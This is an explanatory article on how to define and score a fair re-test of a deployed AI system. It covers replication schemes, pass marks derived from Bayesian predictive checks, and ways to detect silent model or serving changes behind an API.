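# How to define a fair re-test of a deployed AI system

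## What a re-test repeats and what it changes

A re-test of a deployed AI system is a second evaluation of a system that people already use. The evaluator gives the system a set of inputs, scores the outputs, and compares the pass rate with that of the first test. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call for repeated testing after deployment, partly because AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions. This variation also makes a second score hard to interpret.

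Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' billing questions. Last spring it answered 180 of 200 test questions acceptably (90%). Now it answers 172 of 200 (86%). These two scores alone are not enough to tell whether the assistant got worse. A drop of eight questions is much more suspicious if the evaluator gave an unaltered system the same 200 questions than if the evaluator wrote 200 new ones. And if the vendor has retrained the model since spring, the company is now testing a different system.

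### The layers that can differ

The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the lowest layer of the system. Vendors replace the weights when they release a new version, sometimes without changing the product name. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) therefore suggests that evaluators specify a locked version rather than one that its developer keeps updating.

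The system instructions, the text that the operator places ahead of every user message, can change even when nobody edits them. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) describes one way this happens. The chat template, the code that formats each request for the model, often writes the current date into the instructions, so an unchanged test sends a different prompt every day.

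Many assistants also use tools and look things up. If the billing assistant reads the refund policy before it answers, and the company rewrote the policy in June, the answers will differ even though the weights are the same. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) isolates this effect by changing the documents and keeping the weights fixed. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that such changes can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change to its code. Zhou recommends rerunning a frozen set of test cases whenever the model version, prompt templates or retrieval method changes, or when there is a major change to the documents.

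The hardware and software that serve a model turn its weights into answers. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that measure AI, warns that two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. For instance, one may allow less text per request or quantise the weights (store them at lower numerical precision). Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, also includes filters, caching and routing (the rules for where each request is sent) in the configuration under assessment.

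Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) observe in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that when an agent retains state, the system being tested differs from week to week, even if nobody has declared a change. For systems without a permanent memory, the healthcare primer recommends the simple remedy of stateless calls, each of which starts from a blank conversation so that earlier cases cannot affect later ones.

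Outputs also vary by chance, because a language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and samples from them. A setting called temperature controls how far the sampling strays from the most likely choice. Setting it to zero should remove the randomness, but NAAIMES notes that some variation remains in practice, for example from the way the provider processes requests in batches.

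The inputs and the scorer lie outside the system. Customers' questions change with the season and with the company's prices. The scorer, which may be a person, a program or another model with a rubric, decides what counts as acceptable, so a stricter rubric could by itself lower the billing assistant's score from 90% to 86%. Zhao distinguishes changes in the service, in the mix of demands that users make (which reliability engineers call the operational profile), and in the scoring procedure. Each can invalidate a different part of the earlier assessment.

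### Instance, run and replication scheme

An *instance* is an AI system with fixed weights, instructions, tools and serving set-up. A thousand identically configured servers running the billing assistant are therefore one instance, but editing the system prompt creates a second. The documents that an assistant retrieves count as part of its tools. Stored memory reaches the model as text alongside its instructions, so re-testing the same instance requires first restoring the memory to its earlier state. A *run* is one output, or one completed task, that an instance produces for one input.

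Read literally, this definition would create a new instance every midnight, when the date in the prompt changes. The evaluator therefore has to decide which details could matter, fix those, and list the rest as free to vary. Metrology, the science of measurement, has the same rule. Under *repeatability condition of measurement*, the international vocabulary from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology lists the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with repeats over a short time. It adds that a condition counts as a repeatability condition only relative to a specified set of conditions.

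A *replication scheme* is the statement of what a re-test holds fixed and what it draws afresh. Three schemes matter for deployed AI:

- In a *repeat-run re-test*, the same instance gets the same inputs again and produces fresh outputs.
- In a *new-input re-test*, the same instance gets new inputs drawn from the same population as the first set.
- In a *new-instance re-test*, the evaluator tests a different instance, drawn from the process that produced the first.

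The phrase "new draws" can mean fresh outputs from one model or freshly trained models. *Socio-Foundation* (2026), a paper on a model that simulates individual people's behaviour, keeps the two apart. It reports five evaluations of one checkpoint (a saved set of weights), with every response regenerated each time, and states that these repetitions are distinct from experiments that vary the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. It also distinguishes the 6,500 evaluations made in five passes from the 1,300 distinct test cases they cover. From here on, "new draws" means new instances unless the sentence names outputs.

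Crossing the choice of instance with the choice of inputs gives four cells, and each answers a practical question of its own.

| | Same inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Same instance** | Repeat-run re-test: does this assistant still handle these 200 questions as it did in spring? | New-input re-test: how well will this assistant handle the questions that customers ask next? |
| **New instance** | New-instance re-test on the old questions: would another system from the same training process do as well on this particular test? | New-instance re-test on new questions: what should a buyer expect in ordinary use from the next system that the process turns out? |

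An engineer looking for a fault after a move to new servers wants a repeat-run re-test, because any difference in the results then points to the system. A manager deciding whether to keep the assistant in service cares about next month's customers, so last spring's 200 questions matter only as a sample of what those customers will ask. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, draws this distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, and generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

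The grid does not cover a successor that the vendor built by a different process. Testing such a system can show whether it scores higher than the old one, which may be all the company needs to know. But the spring score gives little indication of what the new score should be, because the two systems come from different processes.

### Four statistical terms

Two scores of an unchanged system will rarely agree exactly, and how much they tend to differ depends on the scheme. *Variance* measures this spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Five repetitions that score 88, 89, 90, 91 and 92 have a mean of 90 and squared distances of 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so their variance is 2. Its square root, about 1.4 points, is the standard deviation.

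The *standard error* is the standard deviation of an estimate, such as a test score. It measures how far the estimate would typically move if someone collected the data again. For a simple average over n questions, NIST gives it as the standard deviation of the results divided by √n. If an assistant passes 90% of questions, the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 per question, so the standard error over 200 questions is 0.3/√200, or about 2.1 points. When two tests use separate sets of 200 questions, the variances of their scores add, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 3.0 points. An unchanged assistant's score would therefore fall by 4 points or more about one time in ten.

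Reusing the old questions removes much of that movement. Suppose the billing assistant always gets 170 of the 200 right, always gets 10 wrong, and passes each of the other 20 half the time. Only those 20 can change the score. The standard error of the difference between two tests drops to about 1.6 points, and a fall of 4 points or more happens less than one time in a hundred. NIST recommends a family of statistical models that split the total variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question.

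New instances add a source of spread, which a *hierarchical model* describes by giving each instance its own failure rate, drawn from a common population. Suppose a training process produces assistants with failure rates of 7%, 10% and 13% in equal numbers. If two assistants are picked at random and tested on separate sets of 200 questions, the difference between their measured failure rates has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. A fall of 4 points or more from the first to the second would happen by chance about one time in five.

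All of this arithmetic lets tested units stand for untested ones, which is justified when the units are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order or labels carry no information. Questions shuffled before being divided into a spring set and an autumn set are exchangeable. If the spring questions all date from before a price rise, the questions are not exchangeable, because the label "spring" carries information. An instance that the vendor picked out of ten because it scored best is also not exchangeable with the other nine.

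Random sampling is the clearest reason to treat units as exchangeable, but philosophers of science disagree about whether generalising from a replication requires it. In 2020, the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed a "resampling" account of what a replication is. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, reply that the account is too restrictive about the generalisations that replications allow, and that it misunderstands how random sampling relates to generalisability. If they are right, an evaluator whose questions were not randomly sampled may still be able to generalise from them, but would need to argue why they resemble future questions.

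### What makes a re-test fair

A re-test is fair if the evaluator names the replication scheme in advance, derives the pass mark from that scheme, and either keeps the same scorer or corrects for the change.

The pass mark has to follow from the scheme because the range of results to expect, which statisticians call the predictive distribution, differs so much between schemes. Take a simple rule under which the assistant passes unless its score has fallen by more than two standard errors of the difference. With the invented figures above, the rule gives these verdicts:

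| Scheme | Standard error of the difference | Largest fall that passes | Verdict on 90% then 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat-run | 1.6 points | 3.2 points | Fail |
| New-input | 3.0 points | 6.0 points | Pass |
| New-instance, new inputs | 4.6 points | 9.2 points | Pass |

Anyone allowed to choose the scheme after seeing the 86% can therefore choose the verdict. A vendor would cite new questions in its defence, and a dissatisfied customer would hold the vendor to the old ones. For measurements repeated under different conditions, JCGM asks that the specification state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not. NAAIMES treats preregistration, in which researchers agree on the approach and objectives before collecting data, as best practice for AI evaluations.

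The evaluator also needs to state what kind of agreement they expect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes three "contracts" and recommends that evaluators name one before the run. Bitwise replay requires identical output and is useful for debugging. Task-level reproducibility allows the wording to differ as long as the score stays within a tolerance, and statistical reproducibility requires only that overall figures agree within a declared interval. A repeat-run re-test that samples fresh outputs would almost always fail the bitwise contract, even when nothing is wrong.

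A pass mark can also be a fixed level instead of a permitted fall. Zhao gives a hypothetical example for a customer-support assistant. The operator accepts a version only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure, per billing-dispute conversation, is below 2.5%. (The bound is calculated so that it lies above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests.) The claim also specifies the customer population, a period of validity and limits on what may change. The operator can then work out the size of the test beforehand. If the conversations are independent, 119 without a serious failure are enough.

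NAAIMES allows the evaluator some freedom in how the model produces its outputs, depending on the purpose of the test, but says that scoring criteria, rubrics and graders should always be comparable. If the grader has changed since spring, the most direct correction is to rescore the spring outputs with the new one. That works only if somebody kept those outputs, so NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep full logs, along with the model version, provider, prompts and settings.

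A pass mark from the wrong scheme can be too tight or too loose. If it is too tight, it can fail an unchanged system. An evaluator who puts new questions to the billing assistant but allows only the repeat-run fall of 3.2 points will fail an unchanged assistant about one time in seven, compared with one in fifty for repeat runs. The company may then withdraw a sound system or spend weeks looking for a fault that does not exist, and after a few false alarms its staff will probably stop trusting the test.

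A pass mark that is too loose lets a changed system pass. Suppose a faulty update makes the assistant fail eight questions that it used to get right every time. A repeat-run re-test with its own pass mark catches this about two times in three. With the 6-point allowance borrowed from the new-input scheme, it catches the change only about one time in thirteen.

For a test of a given size, moving the mark reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the evaluator needs more data, and the kind of data depends on the scheme. More runs on the old 200 questions will keep making a repeat-run re-test more precise. They help a new-input re-test only up to a point, after which it needs more questions. No number of runs or questions on a single system can show how much the instances from one training process differ.

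## How predictive checks depend on what is replicated

To derive a pass mark from a replication scheme, the evaluator must predict the second test result from the first. Bayesian statistics has a standard tool for this, the predictive check. Statisticians mostly use it to find out whether a model fits data they already have, but the arithmetic is much the same for a re-test.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, such as a failure rate, before accounting for the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the *posterior*, the updated distribution for that quantity.

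### A posterior predictive check, step by step

Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, put the method in a general form. They write y for the observed data and θ for the unknown parameters of the model. Replicated data, y_rep, are the data that would appear if someone ran the same experiment again tomorrow with the same θ. The check runs as follows:

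1. Fit the model to y, which gives a posterior for θ.
2. Draw one value of θ from the posterior.
3. Simulate a replicated data set from the model with that value, keeping features such as the sample size as they were.
4. Calculate a chosen statistic T for the replicated data, for example the number of failures.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times or so, and see where the observed value T(y) falls among the simulated ones.

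The posterior predictive p-value, Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y), is the share of simulated values at least as large as the observed one. A p-value near 0 means the fitted model seldom produces a T as large as the observed one. Gelman and colleagues recommend also plotting the simulated values, because a plot shows how large the discrepancy is.

One of the paper's examples uses an insurer's records of deaths at each age from 35 to 64. The model assumed that death rates rise with age at an ever faster pace. In the replications, the number of people insured and the death rate at each age stayed the same, and only the number of deaths varied. A measure of overall misfit gave a p-value of 6.3%, which is suggestive but not decisive. A plot was more informative because it showed that the simulated deaths mostly exceeded the real ones at the oldest ages. The paper's explanation is that the insurer had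 very likely screened out some high-risk older customers.

They also advise choosing a statistic that suits how the model will be used. The billing assistant's total number of failures might match the prediction even though its failures on refund questions have tripled. An evaluator who worries about refunds needs a statistic that counts failures on those questions separately.

### Choosing what to replicate

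The replicated data in this recipe use the same θ as the observed data. Gelman and colleagues describe two alternatives. *Prior predictive* replication, which the statistician George Box advocated in 1980, draws new parameters from the prior as well as new data. In hierarchical models, *mixed predictive* replication keeps the population parameters, which describe how groups vary, and draws new groups, each with its own parameter.

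The choice of predictive check depends, in their view, on which hypothetical replications are of interest. Gelman (2007) repeated the point in *Comment*, a reply to other statisticians. He listed the choice of replications and the choice of what to check among the key questions in any model check.

The choice of what to replicate can greatly change the result, even when the data and the model stay the same. Gelman and colleagues imagine 100 observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The observations average 5.1, and the test statistic is their largest absolute value, 8.1. If the replications keep the mean that produced the data, 15% of them reach 8.1 or more, so the observed value is a little high but unremarkable. Prior replication instead draws a new mean from a deliberately vague prior that stretches from −100,000 to 100,000. Almost every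 replicated data set then has a largest absolute value far above 8.1, and the p-value is close to 1.

For AI systems, the groups are instances. Let θ be the failure rate of the tested instance, and let η stand for the population parameters, which describe how failure rates vary between instances from one training process. The predictive distribution for a new-input re-test keeps θ:

p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

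For a new-instance re-test on new inputs, the prediction keeps η and draws a new failure rate, θ_new:

p(y_rep | y) = ∫∫ p(y_rep | θ_new) p(θ_new | η) p(η | y) dθ_new dη

The first test informs the new-input prediction directly, because the re-test will measure the same θ. It informs the new-instance prediction only through η. A repeat-run re-test also keeps each input's own probability of failure, so it would need a more detailed model.

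*Mixed predictive replication for hierarchical models*, in the user guide for the widely used statistics program Stan, explains how to simulate the new-instance case. The analyst draws the population parameters from their posterior, uses them to draw a new parameter for each group, and then simulates data from the new parameters. The simulated data represent observations from groups that were not in the original data.

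### Thirteen failures, judged twice

Suppose that failure rates across the instances from one training process follow a Beta(2, 98) distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 2/(2 + 98) = 2% and a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. One instance fails 5 of 500 inputs. A re-test on 500 new inputs gives 13 failures, and we want to know whether that is a bad sign.

A Beta prior is convenient because updating it only takes addition. Adding the 5 failures to its first parameter and the 495 passes to its second gives a posterior of Beta(7, 593) for this instance's failure rate. The posterior mean is 7/600, or 1.17%, slightly above the observed 1% because the population average of 2% pulls it up.

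If a failure rate follows Beta(a, b), the number of failures k in n new inputs follows a *beta-binomial* distribution:

Pr(k) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k inputs out of n, and B is the beta function, which any statistics package can calculate. With m = a/(a + b) for the average rate, the distribution has

mean = n × m

variance = n × m × (1 − m) × (a + b + n)/(a + b + 1)

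If we knew the failure rate exactly, the variance would be just the part before the fraction. The fraction increases the variance to account for uncertainty about the rate.

For the same instance, a = 7 and b = 593. The mean is 500 × 7/600 = 5.8 failures. The variance is 5.77 × 1,100/601 = 10.6, so the standard deviation is 3.2. Summing Pr(k) from k = 13 to 500 gives 0.036.

For a new instance, a = 2 and b = 98. The mean is 500 × 0.02 = 10 failures. The variance is 9.8 × 600/101 = 58.2, so the standard deviation is 7.6. The same sum gives about 0.30.

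| | Same instance | New instance |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the failure rate | Beta(7, 593) | Beta(2, 98) |
| Expected failures in 500 inputs | 5.8 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| Probability of 13 or more failures | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Smallest count with a probability of 5% or less of that many or more | 13 | 26 |

So 13 failures are a reason to look for a cause if the system was supposed to be the same one, but they are ordinary if the vendor has retrained it by the same process. The 5 failures in the first test don't affect the new-instance column, because the example takes the population as known.

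A limit from the wrong column is too tight or too loose. An evaluator who applies the old-instance limit to new instances, failing any with 13 or more failures, will fail 30% of the instances from an unchanged process. If the old instance's true failure rate has risen from 1% to 3%, the new-instance limit of 26 catches the rise less than one time in a hundred, whereas the limit of 13 catches it about three times in four.

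A common shortcut is to treat the first score as the true failure rate. If the rate were exactly 1%, the probability of 13 or more failures would be only 0.002. This is nearly twenty times too small, because 500 inputs are too few to estimate the rate that precisely.

### The dispute over p-values

The 13 failures were not used to fit the model. An ordinary posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to check it, and statisticians disagree about how much this reuse matters.

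If the model is true, a classical p-value falls below 0.05 in 5% of data sets, below 0.1 in 10%, and so on. Statisticians call such a p-value uniform, and a check with this property calibrated. Posterior predictive p-values are usually not uniform. When the model is true, they tend to cluster around 0.5, so small values occur less often than they would in a calibrated check. Such a check is *conservative*, meaning that it seldom flags a true model but also misses models that are wrong.

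In the billing example, suppose the instance had failed 40 of its first 500 inputs. In a population that follows Beta(2, 98), fewer than one instance in 200 would fail that many, which is good evidence that this one does not belong to that population. But the ordinary check first fits the failure rate to the 40 failures. The posterior becomes Beta(42, 558), with a mean of 7%, and the replicated tests average 35 failures. About 27% of them have 40 or more, so the check does not flag the result.

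*Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (Bayarri and Castellanos, 2007) shows that a posterior predictive check can fail to detect a wrong model. One example used five simulated groups of eight observations. The model assumed that all five group means came from one normal distribution, but one of them came from a distribution with a much higher centre. With the largest group average as the statistic, the posterior predictive p-value was 0.41, which suggests a good fit. In another example, with group means from a skewed distribution, the p-value was 0.38.

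Their preferred alternative, the partial posterior predictive p-value, was 0.01 in both cases. This method fits the model only to the information left in the data once the statistic's value is given, so the statistic cannot influence the prediction it is compared with. In simulations with ten groups and another skewed distribution of group means, the method gave a p-value of 0.05 or less in 42% of data sets, while the posterior predictive p-value was almost never that low.

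Bayarri and Castellanos also analysed the deaths of infants after open-heart surgery at 12 English hospitals. The model has the same form as the billing example, with hospitals in place of instances and operations in place of inputs. Each hospital has its own death rate, and the rates follow a Beta distribution. Bristol, the subject of a public inquiry, had the highest death rate. With the highest death rate as the statistic, they obtained a posterior predictive p-value of 0.23 and a partial posterior predictive p-value of 0.00 to two decimal places.

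Gelman replied that a p-value can be useful without being uniformly distributed. A posterior predictive p-value of 0.2 means that, if the model is right, one future data set in five will match or exceed the real one on the chosen statistic. He calls a quantity with a uniform distribution a *u-value*, and argues that in general one number cannot be both a p-value and a u-value. He also doubts that rejecting false models is a sensible goal, since every model is false. In one analysis of elections, 12.6% of seats had switched party, while the model's 95% interval ran from 13.0% to 14.3%. The model clearly did not fit, but a gap of about one percentage point had no practical importance.

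Gelman's other objection is to the replication scheme. The posterior check that performed so poorly kept every group's parameter, although it was meant to test the assumption about how groups vary. He argues that a check of that assumption should keep the population parameters and draw new groups. Bayarri and Castellanos had included a check very close to this, which they called the empirical Bayes prior check. It redraws the groups but uses a single best estimate of the population parameters instead of averaging over their posterior. It did better than the posterior check, and Gelman suspects that the choice of replication was the reason.

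The results partly support him. For the 12 hospitals, redrawing the groups lowers the p-value from 0.23 to 0.03, low enough to single out Bristol's rate. For the five simulated groups, it lowers the p-value only from 0.41 to 0.13, still far from 0.01. The outlying group raises the estimate of how much groups vary, which makes it look less unusual than it should. Choosing the right scheme therefore does not fully correct for reusing the data, especially when there are few groups.

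Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values whose distributions are far from uniform*, later conceded that the answer depends on the case. In his first example, a single observation of 500 comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The prior for its mean is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 100, so 500 is very improbable in advance. The posterior predictive p-value is nevertheless 0.486. Gelman considers this value right, because the fitted model puts the mean close to 500 and will predict well.

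In his second example, an analyst has 10 out of 1,000 values, fills in the other 990 from the model, and checks whether the full set is skewed. The check will almost never fail, even if the 10 real values are plainly skewed, because the filled-in values far outnumber them. Here, unlike in the first example, he agrees that a calibrated version would be much closer to what the analyst wants.

A re-test largely avoids the problem because its data are new. In *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) proposed comparing the predictive distribution with data the analyst held back from fitting, and proved that such a check is calibrated. So the 0.04 in the billing example has both disputed meanings. It is a direct probability statement about the re-test, and it has a known error rate. If the population really is Beta(2, 98), a rule that flags any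 p-value below 0.05 will flag at most 5% of unchanged instances. A known error rate matters more for a deployed system than for Gelman's exploratory work, because somebody may withdraw the system when it fails.

The evaluator can still lose this advantage by pooling the two tests before making the comparison. The pooled data contain 18 failures in 1,000 inputs, so the posterior becomes Beta(20, 1,080). Under this posterior, the probability of 13 or more failures in 500 inputs is 0.17 instead of 0.04.

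Testing on new data does not correct a wrong choice of what to replicate. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, simulated 500 data sets from a model in which every data point has its own hidden variable, and checked predictions against new data points each time. The p-values were approximately uniform when they drew new hidden variables from the population, but not when they kept those of the original data points, because the prediction then left out the variation between points. An evaluator makes the same mistake by judging a retrained system against the old instance's failure rate.

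### Predicting old groups and new groups

The same choice comes up when analysts compare statistical models by how well they predict. For example, an evaluator with results from several instances might want to know whether a Beta distribution describes the instances' failure rates better than a distribution with more extreme values. The usual approach is cross-validation, which involves leaving out part of the data, fitting each model to the rest, and scoring its predictions for the missing part. The evaluator can leave out single answers or whole instances.

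Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*, distinguish two kinds of shortcut formula, or criterion, that statistical software reports in place of full cross-validation. Both apply to data in which units, such as pupils, are grouped into clusters, such as schools. A *conditional* criterion uses each cluster's own parameter. It corresponds to leaving out single units and measures how well a model predicts new units from the clusters already in the data, so it suits a re-test that gives new inputs to the same instance. A *marginal* criterion averages over the distribution of clusters. It corresponds to leaving out whole clusters and measures how well a model predicts new clusters, so it suits a re-test on new instances.

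Their calculations show how much the marginal and conditional formulas can differ. One uses a well-known data set on coaching for college admission tests in eight schools, with the effects multiplied by four. Each school has one estimate, so leaving out an estimate leaves out the school. Actual cross-validation gave a score of 86.0, where lower means better predictions. The marginal formula gave a similar 85.5, but the conditional formula gave 68.7, which is much too optimistic.

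In another case, Merkle and colleagues found that the choice of criterion changed the ranking of nine models of the test scores of 295 Dutch students, where each student counts as a cluster. Two of the models came out best under the marginal criterion and worst under the conditional one. Several popular programs typically give users the conditional version, and Merkle and colleagues observe that many users do not know there is a choice. They recommend marginal criteria as the default because researchers in their field usually want to generalise beyond the people in the data.

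Leaving out whole groups takes more computing because the analyst has to refit the model once per group. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, compared 11 ways of doing it, including some that need less computing because they reuse a single fit. The standard shortcut, importance sampling, reweights the results of the full fit to approximate a fit without the missing group. It tends to fail because the full fit's estimate of that group's own parameter already depends on the group's data.

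One test used the reaction times of 18 people on restricted sleep. In the simpler of two models, standard importance sampling failed its reliability diagnostic for all 18 people, and every prediction looked better than it was. Averaging over the possible values of the left-out person's parameter, instead of using the fitted value, removed the bias. The fastest method that did so needed about a thousand evaluations of the model per person, compared with about ten million for a full refit.

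For pass-or-fail data, Riha and colleagues found no bias in any of the methods when each group had a single parameter, such as an overall failure rate, but bias appeared when groups had several. An evaluator who models each instance's failure rates on five different topics should therefore be careful with the shortcuts. With only a few instances, refitting the model for each one is probably feasible anyway.

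### A formal test of whether a result replicated

Psychologists have turned the predictive check into a test of whether a second study replicated the first. Zondervan-Zwijnenburg, van de Schoot and Hoijtink (2022), in *Testing ANOVA Replications by Means of the Prior Predictive p-Value*, designed theirs for experiments that compare the averages of several groups. It has three steps:

1. Take the posterior from the original study as the prior for the new one, and simulate the data sets that it predicts, with the new study's sample size.
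2. Write down the finding to be replicated as an inequality, such as "group A scores higher than groups B and C", and measure how far each simulated data set departs from it.
3. Calculate the share of simulated data sets that depart at least as far as the new study does. This share is the p-value.

The test's predictive distribution is called "prior" because the original results come before the new data, but relative to the original study it is a posterior predictive distribution that keeps the parameters. The 0.04 in the billing example comes from the same procedure, with the number of failures as the statistic. The test checks whether the new data come from the same population as the old, so for AI systems it suits a re-test of one instance on new inputs. To test a new instance this way, the evaluator would have to simulate from the mixed distribution instead.

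Because the new study's data are fresh, Zondervan-Zwijnenburg and colleagues can prove that the p-value is uniformly distributed when the study replicates. This guarantee covers only the smaller p-values, because many simulated data sets may satisfy the inequality perfectly and all of these have a p-value of 1. The smaller p-values are normally the ones that matter for rejecting a replication.

They applied the test to pairs of published studies. In the first pair, the original study found that people with depleted self-control favoured information that confirmed their views more strongly than two comparison groups did. More than 90% of the simulated data sets showed this full pattern, but the new study departed from it so far (p = 0.003) that they rejected the replication. In a second pair, about how people adjust their estimates from a starting number, one finding replicated perfectly (p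 = 1.00), but another from the same experiment, about how two influences combine, failed to replicate (p = 0.014). A single re-test can therefore confirm one claim about a system and refute another, so there is reason to write the claims down beforehand.

The test has little power when the original study was imprecise. Power is the probability of rejecting the replication when the original finding does not hold. In simulations with a small original effect and 20 people per group, power was 3% when the new study was the same size and fell to zero when it had 100 people per group. The original results were so imprecise that almost any new result was compatible with them, and collecting more new data could not change that.

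The same thing happens with failure rates. Suppose the first test of the billing assistant had used only 100 inputs, with 1 failure. The observed rate would still be 1%, but the posterior would be Beta(3, 197), and the probability of 13 or more failures in the next 500 inputs would be 0.15 instead of 0.04. Zondervan-Zwijnenburg and colleagues therefore advise reporting the power along with the p-value, and calculating the sample size before the new study begins. For a deployed system, it is best to consider power before the first test, because the size of that test limits every later comparison.

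### What one instance cannot show

The billing example assumed that failure rates follow Beta(2, 98). In practice, an evaluator has often tested a single instance, and one instance cannot show how much instances vary. Its 5 failures in 500 inputs are compatible with many different populations:

| Assumed population | Probability of exactly 5 failures in the first test | Probability of 13 or more in the re-test, same instance | Probability of 13 or more in the re-test, new instance |
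|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 98): mean 2%, wide | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Beta(1, 99): mean 1%, wide | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Beta(10, 990): mean 1%, narrow | 0.14 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

The first result is equally probable under the two wide populations and only about twice as probable under the narrow one, so it gives hardly any reason to prefer one population to another. Yet the new-instance probability ranges from 0.30 to 0.01 across the three. Whether 13 failures are routine or alarming therefore depends on the choice of prior, which the data cannot test.

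The same-instance probability also depends on the assumption, but it stays below 5% in all three rows. If the first test were larger, with 50 failures in 5,000 inputs, the three posteriors for the tested instance would be nearly the same. The new-instance probability would still depend on the assumed population.

Testing more instances is the remedy, although a few may not be enough. Gelman cites the eight-schools data as a case where no single estimate of the population parameters is good, and recommends averaging over the uncertainty in them. In Dutta and Moran's simulations, predictions did not match new data when hidden variables were drawn from a wrongly assumed population. They did match when the population was estimated from a separate sample.

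An evaluator who has only one instance can estimate the population of instances from measured differences between training runs of similar systems, if such measurements exist. Otherwise, the evaluator should calculate the new-instance probability under several plausible populations and report the full range of results. The evaluator should choose those populations and the replication scheme before seeing the re-test score.

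## Checking that the instance is still the same

The 13 failures in the billing example had a probability of 0.04 only if the evaluator tested the same instance both times. A company that runs its own servers can check this by comparing files. An outside tester usually sends requests over the internet through an API and sees only a model name and the text it returns. If something behind that name has changed, the tester will compare the second score with the wrong predictive distribution.

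### What can change behind a fixed name

A provider can serve a different model under the same name. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) confirmed this from the company's public changelog in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Providers can also quantise a model's weights to save money. Of the nine providers that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) audited in *Model Equality Testing*, only two disclosed optimisations that alter a model's outputs.

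Requests can also end up on the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that, from 5 August 2025, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for longer inputs. A load-balancing change on 29 August made this worse, and InfoQ (2025) reports that the bug affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Some users got poor answers while others noticed nothing, which made the bug hard to diagnose.

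A system's instructions can change while its weights stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok on X received a version with modified system instructions. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Concern about such changes goes back at least to 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou studied how ChatGPT's behaviour was changing. They found shifts in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour over several months, according to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026). But they compared openly different versions, so the study is not evidence of silent updates.

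### Why identical requests can give different answers

Sending an old request again to see whether the reply is the same seldom works as a check, even at temperature zero, because computers round each sum to a limited number of digits. The order of addition can therefore change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

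A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, add numbers. *DiFR* (2025) describes a further effect in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (fragment of text) through only part of the network. The other requests in the batch can affect which part a token goes through.

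When two next tokens are almost equally likely, tiny numerical differences can decide which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% across 12 such set-ups, even though the model always chose the most likely token.

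In September 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), by the software company Morph, reports that in their demonstration 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs without the new kernels, and 1,000 matching outputs with them. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, adopted the approach.

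*LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that requires deterministic treatment can cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why deterministic serving is largely confined to debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) proposes the simpler remedy of padding every batch to the same size. *Vosti* (2026) points out that fixed kernels are not enough to make outputs repeatable if the software that schedules requests and reuses earlier calculations gives the kernels different inputs.

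The 2025 kernels also don't make different types of processor give the same results. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) notes that two implementations can each be repeatable and still give different results. If the provider keeps the whole set-up fixed and deterministic, a tester with the same set-up can rerun a request once and look for an exact match. Otherwise, the tester needs statistics.

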